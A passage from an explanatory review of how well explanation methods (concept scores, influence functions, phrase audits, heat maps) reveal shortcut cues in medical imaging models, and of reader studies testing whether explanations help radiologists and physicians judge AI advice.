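When the researchers looked only at the clinical concepts, leaving out the planted cue, they found no significant difference in scores between faulty and normal models. A user who tested the finger joints and the wrist would have seen ordinary scores for a model that graded hands by a hospital tag. The scores may still have differed, but not by enough to clearly indicate a fault.

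The main weakness of TCAV as a safety check is that users can only test for cues they already suspect. To test for a tag, for example, they have to collect images with tags. They can easily suspect a tag because it is visible on the X-rays, but they are less likely to think of a slight blur, a scanner's noise pattern or a difference in contrast. TCAV therefore works best for cues that users could have found by looking at the data.

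### Training examples that make a faulty model look better

The third type of explanation points to training images instead of pixels or concepts. Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image had more weight:

influence = −(g_test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_train

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss for the two images with respect to the model's weights, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Roughly, a training image is influential if learning from it changes the weights in a way that affects the loss on the test image. The calculation is slow and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues did it on a linear model that imitated the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

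A common way to judge such explanations is to measure the share of the most influential training images that belong to the test image's class. This share went up with planted cues. Suppose six of the ten most influential images for an ordinary pre-puberty hand also show pre-puberty hands. For a tagged hand and a model that relies on the tag, all ten might be tagged, and they would all show pre-puberty hands because only that class was tagged in training. The share would rise from 60 to 100 percent, so the faulty model would appear to have learned the class better.

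A person looking at those ten X-rays would notice the tags. But this works only if the test image is also tagged, and choosing a tagged image again depends on luck or on knowing what to look for.

### What people decided when they saw the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. It used the dog photographs, so it says little about radiologists. Participants saw a model's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible misleading cues and others had not. These are the median ratings:

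| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and had been warned about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. The other explanations helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4. But a 3 means they were undecided, and people who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3. The warning alone did not lower the faulty model's rating.

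### Looking for a cue that nobody has listed

ACE, one of several methods that try to find concepts automatically, cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

A long list of ready-made concepts can also reveal an unexpected cue. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model classified CheXpert radiographs as normal or abnormal, and one of its most important concepts was "wiring". The images that activated this concept most showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

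Another approach is to generate images and look for misleading cues in them. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, whose synthetic X-rays can show, for example, that a catheter accompanies a disease. A radiologist looked for such cues in the synthetic images, and three radiologists then found them in a large proportion of the real ones. This approach can reveal a cue that nobody named in advance, provided the viewer can see it.

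For cues that are hard to see, it may be easier to test the data than the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of image property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness network can tell COVID-19 cases from other cases, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can detect the kind of cue that the heat maps and TCAV missed, but someone must first think of the property and train a network for it. It also doesn't show whether a particular model uses the shortcut.

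### An audit of 221 diagnoses on CT scans

In an August 2026 study, Wu and colleagues used a much longer list. Their system, ACT, is a three-dimensional CT version of CLEAR, whose developers had found that atelectasis phrases contributed to its scores for an enlarged mediastinum. ACT learned from the scans and reports of 38,317 patients and scores each scan against 376,194 phrases from those reports.

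The researchers used ACT to predict 221 diagnoses from CT scans of the arteries in the lungs. The diagnoses came from billing-style codes the hospital recorded during the same visit and included many conditions that have little to do with the chest. For each diagnosis, a linear layer learned to predict the code from the combined phrase scores. On 2,612 test scans, the average AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for the image-text model CT-CLIP.

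For the audit, Wu and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each phrase's embedding matched that of the linear layer's weights. They averaged the result over 20 training runs and ranked all the phrases for each diagnosis, so they did not need to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

Only 97 different phrases appeared among the 221 that ranked first. A phrase about calcified walls in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including ventilator dependence. Phrases about drains and stents ranked first for cancer that had spread and for "adult failure to thrive". For other diagnoses, such as pneumonia and bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), the top phrases described the disease itself or closely related findings.

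Calcified arteries are probably a sign of age and general ill health, which make many diagnoses more likely. Whether a model should rely on them depends on the diagnosis. Osteoporosis affects bones that are visible on the scan, so a model that predicts it from the arteries doesn't use the better evidence. Depression has no visible sign on a chest CT, so a model can predict it only from something that often accompanies it. The resulting score may be a fair estimate of risk, but a doctor shouldn't treat it as a finding on the scan.

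Some of the repetition could also come from the embeddings. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a few items often lie close to many others, so the same phrases might top many lists even if the diagnoses had little in common. Repeating the audit with shuffled diagnoses would show how much this contributes.

### Removing the irrelevant phrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to correct the predictions. Clinicians wrote keyword rules to select the relevant phrases for each diagnosis, and the researchers retrained the linear layer using only those phrases. The list contained phrases that directly described the disease for 54 diagnoses and phrases for associated findings for another 32. No phrase matched the remaining 135, so the researchers could not apply the method to most of the diagnoses they had audited.

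In the 86 diagnoses where restricting the list worked, the average AUROC was 0.751 with the restricted list and 0.741 with the full list. AUROC rose for 55 of these diagnoses and fell for 31. The typical restricted list had 1,744 phrases, less than half a percent of the total.

The researchers conclude that the predictions can rest on relevant observations without losing accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. As in CLEAR, every phrase score is a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers. A list of 1,744 phrases could in principle preserve everything in those numbers, including any trace of calcified arteries, even if no phrase mentions an artery. Many phrases are near duplicates, so the real lists probably preserve less. Training another linear layer to detect calcification from the restricted scores would test whether they still contain that trace.

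Shorter lists of phrases can hold less hidden information. For hypovolemia (too little blood in circulation), a list of 56 phrases gave an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.708 for the full list.

The audit has other limits, several of which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks phrases for the model as a whole and leaves out how strongly each phrase matched a given scan, so it cannot explain one patient's prediction. Similar phrases have similar embeddings, so a top-ranked phrase represents a group of related ones. The researchers call the mismatched phrases "candidate" proxies and state that the study does not show that the model used a misleading cue, or stopped using one, in any individual patient.

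ACT also shares the limits of CLEAR's vocabulary. Radiologists seldom write about image sharpness, so this kind of audit would probably have missed the planted blur. The audit exposes a bad cue only if the phrase describing it looks out of place, as calcified arteries do in a list for urinary tract infection.

### Testing at another hospital

A test on outside data can reveal a fault even if no one can name or see the cue behind it. DeGrave and colleagues did not have to know about the markers to find that their networks lost half their performance on data from Spain. The test would also have detected reliance on a scanner's noise pattern or a blur, provided that the noise or blur differed between the hospitals. Such a test also measures how much the fault affects performance, which no heat map or concept score does.

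Testing on outside images doesn't show why performance drops, and it can't reveal shortcuts that work on those images too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well on outside images as on familiar ones. Patient position also differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the images from Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts, and the researchers attribute only a minority of the total performance to real signs of COVID-19.

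Chest drains are a shortcut of this kind, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Researchers can detect a model's reliance on them by comparing its performance on test images with and without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and others did this for a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH collection, as Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. The AUROC was 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for those without. Patients without drains include those not yet treated, who have the most to gain from a correct prediction.

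Pedersen and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear classifiers on MedCLIP's image network and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This doesn't rule out that the model uses drains as a cue. In their first group, the patients without pneumothorax also had drains, so a drain could not help the classifier distinguish them from the patients with pneumothorax. The drain labels for these patients were also unreliable, because they came from software. The researchers checked five of the images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

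## Whether explanations help doctors read images

Studies disagree on whether explanations help a doctor reading a patient's scan decide when to follow AI advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the advice alone.

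This count doesn't include the size of the effects, and some of the six studies may have missed a small effect. Most of the 45 studies used images or video, but only two took place in real clinics. Another limit is that 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers had chosen.

### Accuracy, trust, speed and noticing errors

An explanation can affect how accurate doctors are, how much they trust the AI, how fast they work and how often they notice its mistakes. These do not always improve together. If an explanation persuades a doctor to accept all the AI's advice immediately, the doctor trusts the AI more and works faster, but gets no better at noticing its mistakes. The doctor also becomes exactly as accurate as the AI, which helps a doctor who was less accurate than the AI and harms one who was more accurate.

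Average accuracy can hide cases in which AI misleads doctors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents looked for children's fractures with and without AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent. A good explanation would prevent some of these new errors while preserving the corrections.

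The effect of explanations on trust is even harder to interpret. Ten of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes to the AI. Trust or a similar attitude rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In two of the studies where it fell, the explanations had accompanied wrong advice, so the fall was desirable. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", which means accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, so most cannot show whether a change in trust was appropriate.

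### Three explanations of a cancer stage

Radiologists can like an explanation even when it hardly affects their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists from eight UK institutions, with an average of 14.7 years of experience, to stage lung cancer. PET-CT combines a CT scan with an image of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, as many tumours do. The TNM stage describes the main tumour (T), spread to lymph nodes (N) and spread to distant parts of the body (M).

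Each radiologist staged three patients, with a different kind of explanation for each:

- A heat map marked the areas of the scan that had most influenced the advice. The paper calls this input feature attribution (IFA).
- A feature plot showed general patterns that the AI had supposedly learned from its training data. The paper calls these high-level concepts (HLC).
- A decision tree set out the rules leading to a stage, which the paper calls global algorithmic transparency (GAT).

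A consultant radiologist, rather than a working AI, had prepared the advice and explanations from real reports. The researchers changed one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement. The participating radiologists first chose a stage alone, and could revise it after seeing the advice and again after seeing the explanation. They then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 and discussed it in an interview.

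| Explanation | Likelihood of adoption (median) | Usefulness (median) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Feature plot | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

For adoption, a rating of 3 meant that the radiologist was no more likely to use the system than one without explanations, so all three medians are favourable. The usefulness test is much weaker because it compared the ratings with 1, the lowest possible score, so no rating could count against an explanation.

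Baskerville and colleagues found that radiologists would like to have explanations, but only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, which was a feature plot. They do not report how long the explanations took to read or whether they made staging more accurate.

In the interviews, the decision tree inspired the most trust because it followed the kind of reasoning radiologists use to stage a cancer. The heat map was easy to check against the scan, but it did not show why a lesion led to a particular stage. The feature plot often reduced trust because its abstract format was hard to relate to the patient or the staging rules. Most radiologists still preferred the heat map to the tree, which took more effort to read.

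Some of the distrust was deserved, because the feature plots showed that the patterns the AI had supposedly learned did not match clinical guidelines. But participants often blamed the explanation instead of the AI. A clearer plot might have made the fault easier to recognise without making the AI more trustworthy.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Each radiologist saw only one case per type of explanation, and the explanations always came in the same order, starting with the heat map and ending with the tree. The paper calls its feature plots concepts, but they differ from a list of named findings such as "spiculated margin". The plots' poor ranking is a reason to be cautious about abstract displays, but radiologists might well judge a list of familiar findings differently.

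### Heat maps, boxes and examples on radiographs

Radiographers who read limb X-rays also rarely changed their minds. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 UK radiographers with the extra training needed to write diagnostic reports. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, first without AI, then with Grad-CAM heat maps, and then with the AI's classification of the examination as normal or abnormal.

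When the radiographers saw an abnormality on an image, they completely disagreed with the location shown on the heat map 45.8 percent of the time and completely agreed 22.2 percent of the time. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of the 30 examinations, so they could agree with its diagnosis while rejecting its heat map.

The study by Rainey and colleagues mainly suggests that radiographers trust an AI more when it agrees with them. The rank correlation between trust and agreement was 0.58 for the heat maps and 0.37 for the verdicts. But radiographers said the AI would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 responses, and trust had no clear relation to willingness to change. Both were self-reported. The study used the participants' majority opinion as the correct diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the AI made anyone more accurate.

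An experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice. A local explanation was a box around the area that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical example of the disease shown beside the X-ray, with a statement that the AI worked by such comparisons. Radiologists made both kinds by hand. Each physician read eight cases, usually with correct advice for six and wrong advice for two.

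When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those shown examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct. Boxes therefore made physicians more likely to agree with correct advice, and may have made them more likely to agree with wrong advice too. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

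*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Participants read eight chest X-rays, and the explanations were marks showing where the proposed condition was. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) report in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* that the marks made 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but had no clear benefit for 106 radiologists. Because all the advice was correct, a physician who followed it blindly would have got every case right, so the result does not show that the marks helped anyone judge the advice.

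### When a correct finding supports a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can correctly identify a finding and still make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and lists consolidation as its main evidence. The doctor sees consolidation on the X-ray and becomes more confident in the diagnosis, but the patient has a tumour, which can also cause consolidation. The doctor checked that consolidation was present, but not whether pneumonia was causing it.

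A wrong concept can give the doctor a reason to look again, for example when the model bases its diagnosis on fluid around the lung and the doctor sees none. This works only if the doctor can judge the finding independently. The doctor may also reject a correct diagnosis because the model listed a wrong finding with it.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested right and wrong AI advice, each paired with better and worse explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists, and had each read 80 chest X-rays. For each image, the AI proposed one condition, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The text came from a model trained on radiology reports and described the evidence for the condition,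 often with its location or severity. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

Across all cases, no type of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers separated cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a text explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. When the advice was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

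In one case, the AI wrongly proposed bleeding in the lung's air sacs, but much in its explanations was correct, and participants tended to accept the diagnosis. In another, it wrongly proposed atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. Poor explanations also led participants to reject a correct diagnosis of aspiration, which is food or fluid entering the airways.

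An explanation helps doctors judge an AI's advice only if it looks right more often when the advice is correct. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and its explanation looks right in 60 of those 70 but in only 12 of the 30 where the AI is wrong. The advice is then correct in 60 of the 72 cases with a convincing explanation (83 percent), but in only 10 of the 28 with an unconvincing one (36 percent). If explanations instead look right in 80 percent of cases whether or not the advice is correct, advice with a convincing explanation is still only 70 percent likely to be correct, and any extra confidence is unjustified.

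The ratings in this study measure whether the explanations are medically correct, not whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning. Editing the text to sound more medical could therefore raise the ratings while hiding a model's reliance on a wrong cue.

Participants' impressions were unreliable. They ranked text highest and heat maps lowest. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Lay people had also misjudged heat maps in the experiment with planted captions.

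*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and others on explanations from large language models. Radiologists diagnosed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that doctors themselves often write. Familiarity led to trust in the decision tree in the PET-CT study, but it does not guarantee better decisions.

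### Doctors who saw or corrected concepts

Very few reader studies have tested concept models with doctors, and there is still no good evidence for radiographs. Rafferty and colleagues have not yet evaluated XpertCausal's explanations with radiologists. Ma and Gilhuijs also leave such tests to future work, and their simulated corrections change only the wrong concepts, which assumes that someone already knows which ones are wrong. Harmanani and colleagues had a radiologist grade the explanations for 20 breast cases, but this does not show whether the explanations would improve a doctor's diagnosis.

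The closest study with radiologists used CT scans. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 Dutch participants, mostly qualified radiologists, each assessed seven scans with lung nodules. Everyone saw where the AI had found nodules, whether it classed them as malignant and how confident it was. Half also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location in a list they could not edit.

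Trust fell in the group that saw the features and did not change significantly in the other group. Some participating radiologists had noticed that nodules with similar features received different malignancy predictions. Two expert radiologists had written the features by hand, although the participants believed that the AI had produced them. The features could therefore be accurate without explaining the AI's predictions.

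The number of changed assessments did not differ significantly between the groups. In the two groups combined, participants gave correct advice on follow-up in 94 of 140 assessments before seeing the AI's output and in 100 afterwards. The study by Ewals and colleagues therefore provides some evidence that AI assistance helps, but none that the list of features improved decisions.

The main evidence on doctors changing a model's concepts comes from Furby and colleagues' study of 12 dermatology doctors and trainees. The accuracy of their diagnoses hardly differed whether or not they made changes. The model used 22 concepts and was right on seven of the ten skin images. The doctors made 93 changes, concentrated in about 32 of the 120 readings, and only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. In 48 of the 93, the doctor changed a concept once, setting it firmly to present or absent,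 which the researchers counted as correcting an error. The other 45 were repeated or intermediate adjustments, which can mean that a doctor was unsure or was testing how the model would respond.

Unlike the simulated corrections on knee X-rays, the doctors' changes cannot all count as attempts to correct the model, because the doctors used the controls partly to explore. Exploring may still be useful if it shows them which concepts the diagnosis depends on.

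*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* also had residents read knee MRI scans with a model that gave them a list of conditions. Across all conditions, the inexperienced residents' sensitivity, the share of real conditions they found, rose from 53 to 73 percent. Their specificity, the share of absent conditions they correctly ruled out, fell from 78 to 74 percent. For experienced residents, sensitivity rose from 72 to 78 percent, specificity fell from 84 to 81 percent, and accuracy stayed at 82 percent.

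The residents also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.53 among the inexperienced residents and from 0.37 to 0.52 among the experienced ones. This could mean more consistent care, but readers who follow the same model will also agree on its mistakes. A list of predicted concepts could likewise prompt doctors to find more abnormalities and to report more that aren't there.

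Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that concepts help people resist a wrong prediction. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, lay participants were right 76 percent of the time without help, 81 percent with the model's prediction alone and 83 percent when they also saw its six concepts, though the last two figures did not differ significantly. On emails that the model had classified wrongly, people who saw the concepts but could not edit them were right 68 percent of the time, against 55 percent for those who saw only the prediction. This difference only just reached statistical significance. A concept that plainly did not fit the email may have alerted participants to the error, but a radiologist judging a faint opacity faces a harder task.

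### The time it takes to check

In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, participants took 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Showing both would therefore add about nine and a half minutes over 80 X-rays. The added time did not depend significantly on whether the explanation was correct.

A list of concepts could take much longer if the doctor checks every item. XpertCausal has 11 concepts. If each took three seconds, checking them all would take 33 seconds, nearly as long as those participants spent on a whole X-ray without an explanation. Lay people struggled with long lists of concepts in photographs, so Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts.

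Doctors may skip the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which physicians and pharmacists ignored explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or likely to delay a decision. Others looked for whatever confirmed their first judgement. If doctors read images faster in these studies, they may therefore have understood the explanation quickly or not checked it at all.

The radiologists in the PET-CT study wanted to choose how much detail they saw and to see more for difficult cases. A concept model could show the few findings that contributed most and let doctors open the full list if they disagree with the model. This would save time on routine X-rays, but it would do little for a doctor who agrees with the model's wrong diagnosis and never opens the list.
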